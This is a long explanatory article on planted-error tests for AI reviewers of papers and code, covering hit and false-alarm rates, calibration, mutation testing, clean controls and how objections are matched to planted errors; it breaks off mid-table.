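# Testing AI reviewers with planted errors: what the benchmarks show about calibrated doubt

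## What a planted-error test is and why it needs correct work

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that judges whether work such as a mathematical proof, a code change or a scientific paper is sound. Some reviewers only accept or reject the work, while others write pages of criticism. A planted-error test measures how well a reviewer judges. The testers put a known mistake into some pieces of work, leave others unchanged, and record which ones the reviewer accepts and which it rejects.

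People already rely on these reviewers a good deal. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, attached one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. About 47% said that their organisations use AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Anthropic's model Claude now writes about 90% of the code for the company's own coding tool, and one proposed change at the company went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

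### The missing answer key

The quality of AI reviews is hard to measure because usually nobody knows which pieces of work are flawed. After AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones for spotting technical errors but also thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Both findings are opinions. Nobody had a list of the errors in the 22,977 papers, so nobody could count how many the reviews missed.

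King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. That is a strong result, but it only compares the two kinds of review, and the better one can still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

Testers also cannot assume that work is correct because it looks finished. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, charts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 mathematics papers from before August 2026. Only about 36% had no counterexample. Most of the rest had a literal gap or an error with a simple repair, but in about 6% a central claim needed reworking.

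Code review has the same problem in a worse form, because programmers can't check a review comment by running tests, as they can with code. Some researchers ask experts to list every real issue in a set of code changes and use the list as an answer key. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found that these lists never seem to be complete. Each time experts went back over the same 50 changes, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed. Incentives make the problem worse, and the paper remarks that every vendor that publishes a benchmark comes first on its own.

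Their alternative is to count a suggestion as useful if a developer acts on it and not useful if the developer ignores it. This yields over 500,000 judged code changes, but more than half show no human activity after the review, and silence could mean that the comment was useless or that nobody read it. Even with better data, this method would measure developers' priorities rather than whether the code has a bug.

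An incomplete answer key makes false alarms especially hard to count. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) compares code review agents' comments with a list of known defects and reports how many of those defects the agents find. It gives no figure for wrong comments, because a comment that matches nothing on the list may still be right.

Planting an error avoids part of this problem because the testers know what the flaw is and where it is. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, for instance, Litvak (2026) took one of ten psychology papers and deleted the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Testers can then check whether a reviewer notices the omission. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a large study of real reviews that had no record of the true defects, also recommends injecting known bugs into realistic code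 changes and comparing what different reviewers find.

### Four outcomes

Planting an error establishes the right verdict only for flawed work, so a test also needs correct work. Suppose a test has 100 flawed items and 100 correct ones. Rejecting a flawed item is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a correct item is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. The hit rate is the share of flawed items rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items rejected. The figures below are invented to show how the counts behave.

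| Reviewer | Hits (of 100 flawed) | Misses | False alarms (of 100 correct) | Correct acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

The reviewer that rejects everything has a perfect hit rate, but it is useless because it gives the same verdict whatever the work contains. A test made only of flawed items would rank it first, above the two reviewers that can tell good work from bad. Its failure shows up only in the right-hand columns, and filling those in requires clean controls, which are correct versions of the work with no planted error.

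The strict and lenient reviewers both give the right verdict on 160 of the 200 items, and they are exactly equal on the standard measure of sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer separates flawed from sound work. The strict reviewer gets more hits, 90 against 70, only because it has a lower threshold, meaning that it needs less evidence of a problem before it rejects an item.

Real tests run into this. Litvak planted 100 errors and ran eleven AI systems on the altered papers. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set to reason at length, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments in all, against Reviewer3's 125, and in general the systems that caught more errors commented more. Did GPT-5.5 read the papers better, or did it just complain about more things? Probably some of both, but the test can't separate them, because it did not measure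 false alarms. Litvak is frank about this: "Recall is now measurable; precision is not." (Recall is the hit rate; precision is the share of a reviewer's complaints that are right.)

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier AI reviewers and benchmarks for scientific papers. By their count, only one had properly checked for false alarms on clean copies, and another had done so in part. The list shows no such check for Biswas and colleagues, who tested the AAAI-26 system on 783 deliberately damaged papers. It caught 64% of the errors, against 43% for a single plain prompt. Without results on clean copies, that gain could come from more accurate reading, a lower threshold for flagging errors, or both.

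*CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review agents, reports that pressing an agent to find more bugs makes its output noisier, while an agent under less pressure misses some of the bugs.

### What "calibrated" can mean

Whether the strict or the lenient reviewer is better depends on what it reviews. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are flawed. The lenient reviewer catches 35 of the flaws and raises 95 false alarms, while the strict one catches 45 and raises 285. Catching ten more flaws is worth 190 more false alarms if the items are changes to a reactor's control software, but not if they are typo fixes on a website.

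In one sense of the word, a reviewer is calibrated when its threshold for reporting a flaw suits the share of items that are flawed and the harm done by each kind of mistake, missing a flaw or flagging correct work. Zhang and colleagues come close to this idea with a public leaderboard that lets users choose how much to weigh missed issues against useless comments. They found that this choice materially changes how the tools rank. They also point out that scoring tools only on hits rewards them for commenting too much, while scoring only on precision rewards them for staying silent.

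Forecasters use "calibration" differently, to mean that a reviewer's stated confidence in its verdicts matches how often they are right. Among the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. A worthless reviewer can still meet this standard. If it rejects all 200 items in the example above with 50% confidence in each verdict, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly.

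"Calibrated doubt" combines a suitable threshold for rejecting work with responsiveness to evidence. A responsive reviewer becomes more willing to reject a paper as the signs of a flaw get stronger and less willing as they get weaker, and its judgment does not change when only the tone of the request does. A single hit rate on one set of papers cannot establish that a reviewer has calibrated doubt.

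### From seeded bugs to language models

The method is much older than language models. At the start of the 1970s, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors in a program without telling the programmer where they were, and recording how many the programmer found. He took the idea from an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens in eight-hour stretches for events that rarely happened. Artificial blips kept the operators alert and provided a running estimate of each operator's performance.

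Harlan Mills of IBM turned this into a way of estimating how many bugs remain in a program. If testers find 80 of 100 seeded bugs, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too. So if they have found 40 real bugs, the program had about 50, and about 10 remain. The estimate holds only if seeded bugs are as hard to find as real ones. Litvak suggests a similar calculation for scientific papers, which assumes that if reviewers catch only 10% of some type of planted error, papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers report. As Litvak notes, this fails for any error that no reviewer can catch, and seven of the 100 planted errors got past every system.

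Medical journals began trying the method on human referees in the 1990s. Baxt and colleagues (1998) planted errors in a fictitious manuscript. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential referees. Of the 221 who responded, 16% spotted no errors, half spotted two or fewer, and nobody spotted more than five.

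The largest of these experiments had 607 BMJ referees. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave some of them face-to-face training, some a self-taught package and some nothing. They sent all the referees the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Training made little difference, and on average the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

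Those are poor scores, though counting errors can be a bit unfair to the referees. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, one referee from the BMJ's eight-error experiment described judging the paper beyond repair, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. That review scores only three out of eight, even though its verdict on the paper was correct.

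Because every manuscript in these experiments was flawed, a referee who recommended rejection out of habit would have got every verdict right. Schroter and colleagues found that referees who rejected a paper had seen more of its errors. Over 60% of them named the most commonly detected flaw, a biased randomisation, against under 40% of those who did not reject, so the rejections were not just habit. But Callaham found, in a study in the medical journal JAMA, that how often referees recommended acceptance was a poor guide to their ability to detect flaws in a fictitious manuscript, so strictness and skill at finding errors seem to be different things in people too.

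In an early test of this type on language models, Liu and Shah (2023, *ReviewerGPT?*) wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error in each and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether the claims were correct. The first prompt asked for a check of the claims, the second added a worked example, and the third gave GPT-4 the paper a few sentences at a time. GPT-4 answered each prompt three times, which made nine responses per paper. A paper counted as a success if any of the nine named the error, and GPT-4 succeeded on 7 of the 13. Eight other models of the time, tested with only the first prompt, found none of the errors.

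The any-of-nine rule is generous. Liu and Shah defend it by pointing out that an editor could also run a model many times and flag a paper whenever one run finds something. But each extra run is also another chance to object to something correct. The experiment used 13 flawed papers and no sound ones, so it could not show how often sound papers would be wrongly flagged.

One of Liu and Shah's test papers claimed an impossibly fast method for sorting lists that contain only non-prime Fibonacci numbers greater than 9. One GPT-4 response rejected the paper's claims on the false ground that hardly any such numbers exist, and misidentified 55 as a prime. It missed the real error, which was the sorting speed. Liu and Shah scored this response as a miss and a false alarm, but a test that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have scored it as a hit. To count as a right-reason hit, a rejection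 must name the planted flaw.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the tests have grown from 13 short papers to hundreds of errors in full-length ones. We still don't know what the scores show about calibration, in any of its three senses. We also don't know whether they measure a disposition, meaning the reviewer's own tendency to doubt across tasks, wordings and occasions, or only skill at one kind of task.

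## How errors are planted and whether they resemble real ones

To make a test item, testers choose work they believe is sound, decide what type of error to plant, and make the edit. Then they check that the edit has created a real flaw and that nothing else in the item gives it away. These checks are tedious and easy to skimp on, and at least one striking result below came from items that should have failed them.

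### One solution, four errors

Suppose the question is how many pencils each class in a school gets, and a correct solution takes five lines:

1. Each box holds 12 pencils.
2. The school buys 15 boxes.
3. It therefore has 12 × 15 = 180 pencils.
4. Nine classes share the pencils equally.
5. Each class gets 180 ÷ 9 = 20 pencils.

Testers could damage this solution in at least four ways.

| Planted error | What changes | What a reviewer must do to catch it |
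|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Line 3 says 12 × 15 = 171, but line 5 still starts from 180 | Redo the multiplication, or just notice that 171 has turned into 180 |
| Consistent wrong answer | Line 3 says 171, and line 5 becomes 171 ÷ 9 = 19 | Redo the multiplication, because the lines now agree with each other |
| Invalid step | Line 3 becomes 12 + 15 = 27, and line 5 becomes 27 ÷ 9 = 3 | Ask whether adding makes sense here, because every calculation is correct |
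| Deleted premise | Line 4 disappears | Notice that nothing explains the 9 or the equal shares, because every remaining line is true |

A benchmark would count each of these as one error, but they test different abilities. A reviewer that only compares the lines with each other catches the wrong number but misses the consistent wrong answer. One that redoes every calculation catches both but still misses the invalid step. The hit rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors, which the testers choose. Zubeldia and colleagues make part of that choice explicit by planting four types of error at three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant.

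Deleting a premise may not create an error. If the question in this example had already included the fact that nine classes share the pencils equally, line 4 would only repeat it, and the solution would still be correct without that line. A reviewer that accepted the remaining four lines would be right, but the testers would record a miss.

### Edits that create no flaw

Software engineers know this problem from mutation testing, which measures how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and the engineers count how many the tests catch. Some changes don't affect the program's output. The course notes *Lecture 2* give the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b and b otherwise. Replacing "<" with "≤" doesn't change the result, because the two versions return different variables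 only when a and b are equal.

Such harmless mutants are common. *Large Language Models for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2024) cites research in which they made up 4% to 39% of mutants in real projects, and *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates of 5% to 20%. No program can reliably identify all of them, because the problem is undecidable.

A few harmless items labeled as buggy can distort a whole benchmark. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) collected 120 pairs of small chip designs, one correct and one buggy, and showed them to twelve models one design at a time. A simulator had confirmed that every design labeled buggy failed its test. Mahmud then examined the designs that had narrowly failed and found that six had no logical fault. They had failed because of quirks in how the simulator handles timing.

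Those six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses. Three of them accounted for all the apparent misses on bugs from one source, and the models had been right in those cases. Most models had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from that source, which had also looked like a blind spot.

Human checks can also remove a lot of material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields. Experts marked only 222 of the 319 items in its main medical set as reliable enough to use. Other benchmarks skip this step. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors and recorded each one as it was planted, but did not have the list independently checked.

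Planted errors can also come with clues that give them away. Mahmud threw out items with such clues, for example a code comment that marked the correct line. Subtler clues, such as a sentence in a slightly different style, are harder to spot, but testers can measure their effect by also making harmless edits. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how Dycke and Gurevych edited AI papers, making 391 changes that break the support for a claim and 540 that leave the science intact. A reviewer that reacts to the traces of editing rather than to the flaw will object to both kinds of change about equally often.

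### Rules, models and experts

Mutation tools plant errors by fixed rules. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used four: changing a whole number to 0, 1, −1 or one of its neighbours; swapping an operator such as + for a similar one; reversing the condition in an "if" or "while"; and deleting a statement. Anyone can repeat this exactly, and the edits don't reflect any person's style. But rules like these can produce only slips, not bugs that come from misunderstanding the problem.

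A language model can plant subtler errors, in both prose and code. *Tricky²* (2026) instructed GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to add exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting alone, and report where the bug was. These instructions guard against errors in the planting itself. A model that rewrites a passage may accidentally add a second error, and a reviewer that correctly reports it is then marked as raising a false alarm. The model may also change nothing. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) found that language models tend to produce many "mutants" identical to the original code.

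Model-made errors can also read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant 1,164 contradictions in papers from AI conferences. Human raters who looked at 50 of them found that 8% sounded obviously AI-written and 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could flag such a passage without understanding the error.

Making each planted error look natural is apparently not enough to make the whole set resemble real errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 164 of 196 model-written programs for the work of real students and rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' own. But as a set, the model's errors were much too uniform. About two-thirds were of two types, faulty conditions and mistakes at boundaries, while 28% of the real students' programs had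 errors that fitted none of the named types.

In *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark, specialists planted a small number of conceptual errors in research texts and explained why each one matters. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could simply look up, unsupported false statements, and edits that make the text incoherent. Planting errors this way is slow, so expert-made sets tend to be small.

It's also hard to judge by eye how realistic an error is. Andrews and colleagues used seven small programs in which ten people had planted bugs by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. These bugs were harder for tests to catch than real ones, while the rule-made mutants were about as hard to catch as real ones. The evidence is limited, because only one program in the study, written for the European Space Agency, had real bugs.

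### Keeping only what the models miss

Planted errors are often too easy, so testers run some leading models on the items and keep the ones the models get wrong, or label them as difficult. This makes the test harder, but its difficulty then depends on which models the testers used.

Testing only on errors that one reviewer missed makes that reviewer look far worse than an equally good one. For example, two reviewers might each catch 70 errors out of 100, with no connection between which errors they miss. If the testers keep only the 30 errors that the first reviewer missed, its score falls to zero, while the second still catches about 21.

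*SciReview* grades its errors by how far three frontier models agree on them, and reports results for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If any of these models also did the grading, the comparison between them is skewed in the way just described. GPT-5.4 had the highest average hit rate, 62%, but fell to 10% under a rule that disqualifies a run for a single false positive. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. GPT-5.4's drop is so large that false alarms probably affect the ranking more than the filtering does.

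Mahmud handles the problem better. The chip benchmark has a "Hard" set of 22 pairs that at least six of the twelve tested models got wrong. Mahmud presents this set as a target for future models, not as an unbiased measure of those twelve.

### Litvak's hundred errors

Litvak ran into nearly all of these difficulties. Litvak and Claude drew up a list of 62 types of error in experimental psychology, partly from existing checklists, and Litvak planted ten errors in each paper. The first version was far too easy for leading models. Litvak then made the errors subtler over several rounds, largely by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that meta-analysis requires.

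GPT-5.5's top score of 71 comes from the final version. If Litvak had stopped at the first version, leading models would have scored close to perfect. So the 71 is useful for comparing GPT-5.5 with other systems on the same errors, but it isn't an estimate of the share of errors GPT-5.5 would find in an ordinary psychology paper.

The systems missed different errors. Together, the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google caught 91 of the 100, and adding two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A second review therefore seems more useful when it comes from a different model, though the combined reviews also include each model's false alarms.

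All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study plan before collecting the data) and a sentence saying that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

It is unclear whether that counts as failing to spot an error. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures, which is fair. But the edited paper contains no false statement, and an honest paper may lack these disclosures too. Deleting line 4 from the pencil solution leaves an unexplained 9 as a clue, but deleting a disclosure can leave none. Whether a reviewer who doesn't mention the omission has missed an error therefore depends on what the testers think every paper must include.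 Deletion avoids the problem of an editing model's style, but it makes the answer key more debatable.

Litvak also acknowledges that nobody checked all 100 errors by hand, and that they are spread evenly over the types although nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. The scores are too high if omissions are among the most common real errors, and may be too low if omissions are rare.

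### How many errors to plant

Ten errors is a lot for one paper. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. It will find an error in 30% of papers with one planted error and in about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of papers with ten. Testers can learn very little about the reviewer from an accept-or-reject verdict on such a paper, so they have to count the errors it finds.

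Reviewers might also stop looking after they have found a few errors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting one, three, five or nine security flaws in long code files. Five models were given a list of 25 types of flaw and asked which ones each file contained. The models were already modest by the standards of late 2025 and are well out of date now. The table gives the hit rates of Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall according to the paper.

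| Language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C++ | 82% | 44% | 37% | 45% |
| JavaScript | 93% | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In C, the share of flaws found drops by half, although the number found rises from about one per file to about four. Pushkar and colleagues conclude that models in effect stop after finding a few issues. The Python results don't fit this conclusion, since Llama did best on the files with the most flaws.

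Inconsistencies in the paper are a reason to be careful with these figures. According to the abstract, hit rates fall below 30% in complex Python files, but the lowest rate in the Python results is 31%, for files with three flaws. The Python results for one model, Mistral Small 3.2, match its C results to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The dataset is listed as 40,000 files in one place and roughly 16,000 in another.

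A bigger worry is that some of the flaws may never have been planted. Pushkar and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite each file with all the requested flaws, and they describe no check that it did so. If the model planted only five of nine requested flaws, a perfect reviewer would score 56%. The hit rates could therefore have fallen as much because the model failed to plant flaws as because reviewers missed them.

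It's also odd that the tested models almost never named a type of flaw missing from the answer key. The files came from GitHub, and the researchers assumed they had no flaws other than the planted ones. Results for clean files might help explain this, but the paper gives none.

A reviewer's hit rate plausibly depends on how many errors an item contains, so testers should report that number. This experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is.

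### Whether planted errors stand in for natural ones

The best evidence for planted errors comes from mutation testing, in which small errors are planted in a program to make faulty versions called mutants. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five large Java programs. For each bug, they compared sets of tests that differed only by one test that exposes the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, adding that test should also catch more mutants, and for 73% of the bugs it did. In a second experiment, with automatically generated tests, the sets that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real bug. This held even when they counted only mutants in code that both sets of tests covered.

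For 17% of the bugs, no obvious rule would have produced a matching mutant. Most of these bugs were wrong algorithms that developers had to modify or rewrite. A few were surplus code that had to be removed, and a mutation tool would have had to generate that code to reproduce the bug.

This is decent support for mutants, but test suites run the program, while many AI reviewers only read it. A swapped operator may be obvious to a reader even if its effect is so rare that no test triggers it. A correlation also shows only that tests that do better on mutants tend to do better on real bugs, so a reviewer that catches 70% of mutants won't necessarily catch 70% of real bugs.

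Mahmud compared planted and natural errors directly for AI reviewers. For 42 of the chip designs, the benchmark had both a rule-made mutant and a natural bug, left by a language model that had tried to write the design. The twelve reviewers, which included Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The comparison is unusually clean because the designs and their correct versions are the same for both kinds of error. Both miss rates are low, though, and the results might differ for bugs written by people.

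Errors planted by a language model may resemble real ones more closely than errors planted by rule. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites a study in which model-made mutants did 1.8 times as well as rule-made ones on a measure of how closely they match real bugs.

The gap looks wider for scientific papers. The review system that Teo and colleagues built on Claude Sonnet 4 caught over 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. On papers withdrawn because of real errors, it caught 26%, even when a review only had to raise a similar concern. Part of this drop has other causes. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers, and some authors gave only vague reasons for withdrawing.

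In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used real bugs instead of planted ones. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents based on ten models then searched the old code for bugs. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a listed bug.

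Most of the reports were right, despite those poor numbers. A panel of AI judges, which Paina and colleagues validated against a human grader, confirmed about 85% of the reports it examined. The agents were finding real bugs, but different ones from those that maintainers fix.

The two groups of bugs also differ in type. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons make up about 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the code should support make up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. Mutation rules produce wrong arithmetic and comparisons in bulk, so a benchmark built with them probably overstates how well agents find the bugs that maintainers care about. Unhandled inputs are more like Litvak's omissions, where the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

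But the 20.8% isn't directly comparable to a hit rate on planted errors. The agents had to search whole projects, averaging 57,000 lines of code, whereas most planted-error tests give the reviewer one file or one paper. Maintainers also fix bugs according to their priorities and available time, so the list isn't a representative sample of all the bugs in the code.

If a benchmark uses natural errors, someone has to find them to make the answer key, a problem that planting was meant to avoid. Experts can do this when the work is short, as in ProcessBench, where they marked the first mistake in mathematical solutions written by models. It's harder for whole software projects. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of their listed bugs by hand, they rejected 12 as incorrect. An AI agent had already rejected 17 of the same 100, and only six bugs were rejected by both.

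## How correct work is supplied and false alarms are counted

Testers need correct work to mix in with the flawed items, and the easiest source is the original version of each flawed item. Zubeldia and colleagues took 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave reviewers four versions of each: the original and three damaged copies, nearly all with four planted errors. But using the originals as clean controls assumes that they contain no errors.

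Other testers ask experts to check the solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had language models solve mathematics problems and asked three experts to mark the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. If the three disagreed, up to two more experts joined in, and the solution stayed only if three of them gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, which left 2,221 flawed ones and 1,179 correct ones. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark in logic and science, also used three annotators per solution and discarded about 15%. The discarded solutions probably include many of the hardest to judge, so the remaining controls may be easier than real work.

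Test designers can also build items from scratch. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short science answers from sentences that made either a required point or a similar-sounding but different one. The right verdict on each point follows from how Zhu built the answer, so nobody has to judge it afterwards. However, such answers are much simpler than a paper or a program.

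For code, a natural control is a program that passes its tests, but such a program can still be wrong because tests cover only some inputs. For example, a function that should return the smaller of two numbers but always returns the first will pass every test in which the first number is smaller.

In mathematics, a correct final answer is also weak evidence that the solution is correct. Even when the final answer was correct, the ProcessBench experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest olympiad-level problems. Models from 2024 or earlier wrote these solutions, so the figures are probably lower for current models. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) still used 720 solutions as clean controls because their final answers were right. Three AI reviewers accepted between 90% and 98% of them,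 and some of the rejections may have been justified.

### Why testers pair the items

A control is most useful when it is identical to a flawed item except for the planted error. ProcessBench has no such matched pairs, and its flawed solutions tend to be longer than its correct ones. In one of its sets, 17.8% of the flawed solutions have ten or more steps, compared with 8.9% of the correct ones. A reviewer could therefore do better than chance just by rejecting long solutions.

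Twins have the same topic and style and nearly the same length, so a difference between the two verdicts is much easier to trace to the planted error. Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. Taşaltı and colleagues compared verdicts on the same 720 solutions with and without each edit, using a test based only on the pairs whose verdicts differed. For V4-Flash, a DeepSeek model, they could measure the effect of one kind of edit to within 1.5 percentage points. With two unrelated sets of 720 solutions, the margin would have been about 2.6 points.

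Pairing also helps with flaws that were already in the original, because both versions contain them. If a reviewer rejects both versions for the same reason, the planted error didn't cause the rejections. But the false-alarm rate comes from the controls alone, so those flaws can still distort it.

### Flaws in the clean copies

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 to count the errors in published AI papers. One model lists objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas or numbers that contradict each other, and a second removes those it classifies as false alarms. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

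They then checked 316 of the flags by hand, in 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The false flags typically came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. To estimate how many errors the checker misses, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

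By these figures, the checker flagged about 3.9 genuine mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832), and by Mills's method for seeded bugs, each paper has perhaps six or seven in all (3.9 ÷ 0.6). The estimate is rough, partly because the 60 hand-checked papers all had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake. Most of the mistakes are minor, but the checker flagged a potentially serious one in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

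One of the confirmed mistakes is in a robotics paper that gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Suppose testers use this paper as a clean control. A reviewer that reports the mismatch is right, but the answer key lists no errors, so the testers record a false alarm. A reviewer that misses the mismatch gets credit for a correct acceptance. If nearly every published paper has some genuine mistake, and any objection counts as a rejection, then a perfect reviewer will reject nearly every control and score almost the same as a reviewer that rejects everything.

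Expert checking reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) examined 50 false alarms on ProcessBench solutions that experts had marked correct and found that 82% of the alarms were simply wrong.

So testers who use real papers can't count every objection to a control as false. They have to judge each objection, and many testers don't. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in papers, reports only hits, as Litvak did, arguing that only an expert can tell a flaw the reviewer made up from one that was already in the paper.

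### Matching objections to planted errors

The first step in scoring is to decide whether anything in a review describes the planted error, which takes some care when the review is free text. Litvak had to revise the matching procedure several times because the AI agent that wrote it kept using methods that were too crude.

Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to make 4,084 such decisions. Each model received the review and the list of planted errors and voted on whether the review had caught each error, with the majority deciding. When the vote was split or the models were unsure, the Anthropic model rechecked the decision using the full paper. These rechecks reversed 2.7% of all decisions.

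The three models agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.9 between their votes. Close agreement is expected because matching is mostly looking things up in a list, but models can agree and still be wrong. One of the researchers therefore matched the reviews of a single paper by hand, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a hit that the researcher rejected, so the hit rate on that paper was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

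Five cases prove little, but Zhu measured a similar leniency in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the required points that answers had missed and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points they had made. Zhu recommends reporting the two rates separately, because the overall error rate of 4.7% doesn't show that nearly all the errors are of the first kind.

Testers can correct for a matcher's errors if they have measured them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used GPT-5.4 to find criticisms that two reviewers of the same paper had in common. On 164 pairs of criticisms that the researchers had labeled by hand, the model recognised 87.1% of the real matches and mistook 3.2% of the non-matches for matches. Suppose that 3% of all pairs really match. The model will then report

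0.03 × 0.871 + 0.97 × 0.032 ≈ 5.7%,

which is almost twice the true share, because there are so many non-matches to get wrong. Reversing the calculation gives the correction:

true share = (reported share − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032).

The result is only as good as the two error rates, which here rest on 164 pairs.

### How exact a hit must be

To score a right-reason hit, a reviewer must do more than reject the work, but tests differ in what else they require. Zubeldia and colleagues check whether the review identifies the planted error. ProcessBench, which uses naturally occurring errors, requires only the number of the first wrong step.

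It asks for the first wrong step because later steps are hard to label. In the pencil problem, for example, the step 171 ÷ 9 = 19 correctly divides a wrong number, so experts could disagree about whether it contains an error. The first wrong step is usually clear.

A step number is easy to score without a panel of models, but a correct one doesn't establish that the reviewer understood the error. In a seven-step solution, a reviewer that guesses will be right one time in seven. A reviewer that rejects a flawed solution but points to the wrong step scores no better than one that accepts it. This is reasonable if someone will use the review to fix the solution. If the aim is only to stop flawed work from getting through, this scoring understates how often the reviewer would do so, and testers should also report the plain rejection rate.

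### Judging the remaining objections

Objections that match no planted error are harder to score, and every objection to a clean copy is of this kind. Zubeldia and colleagues first have GPT-4.1 pick out the definite objections, leaving out tentative ones, and sort them into four types. A different judge then assesses each type.

| Objection about | Judge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
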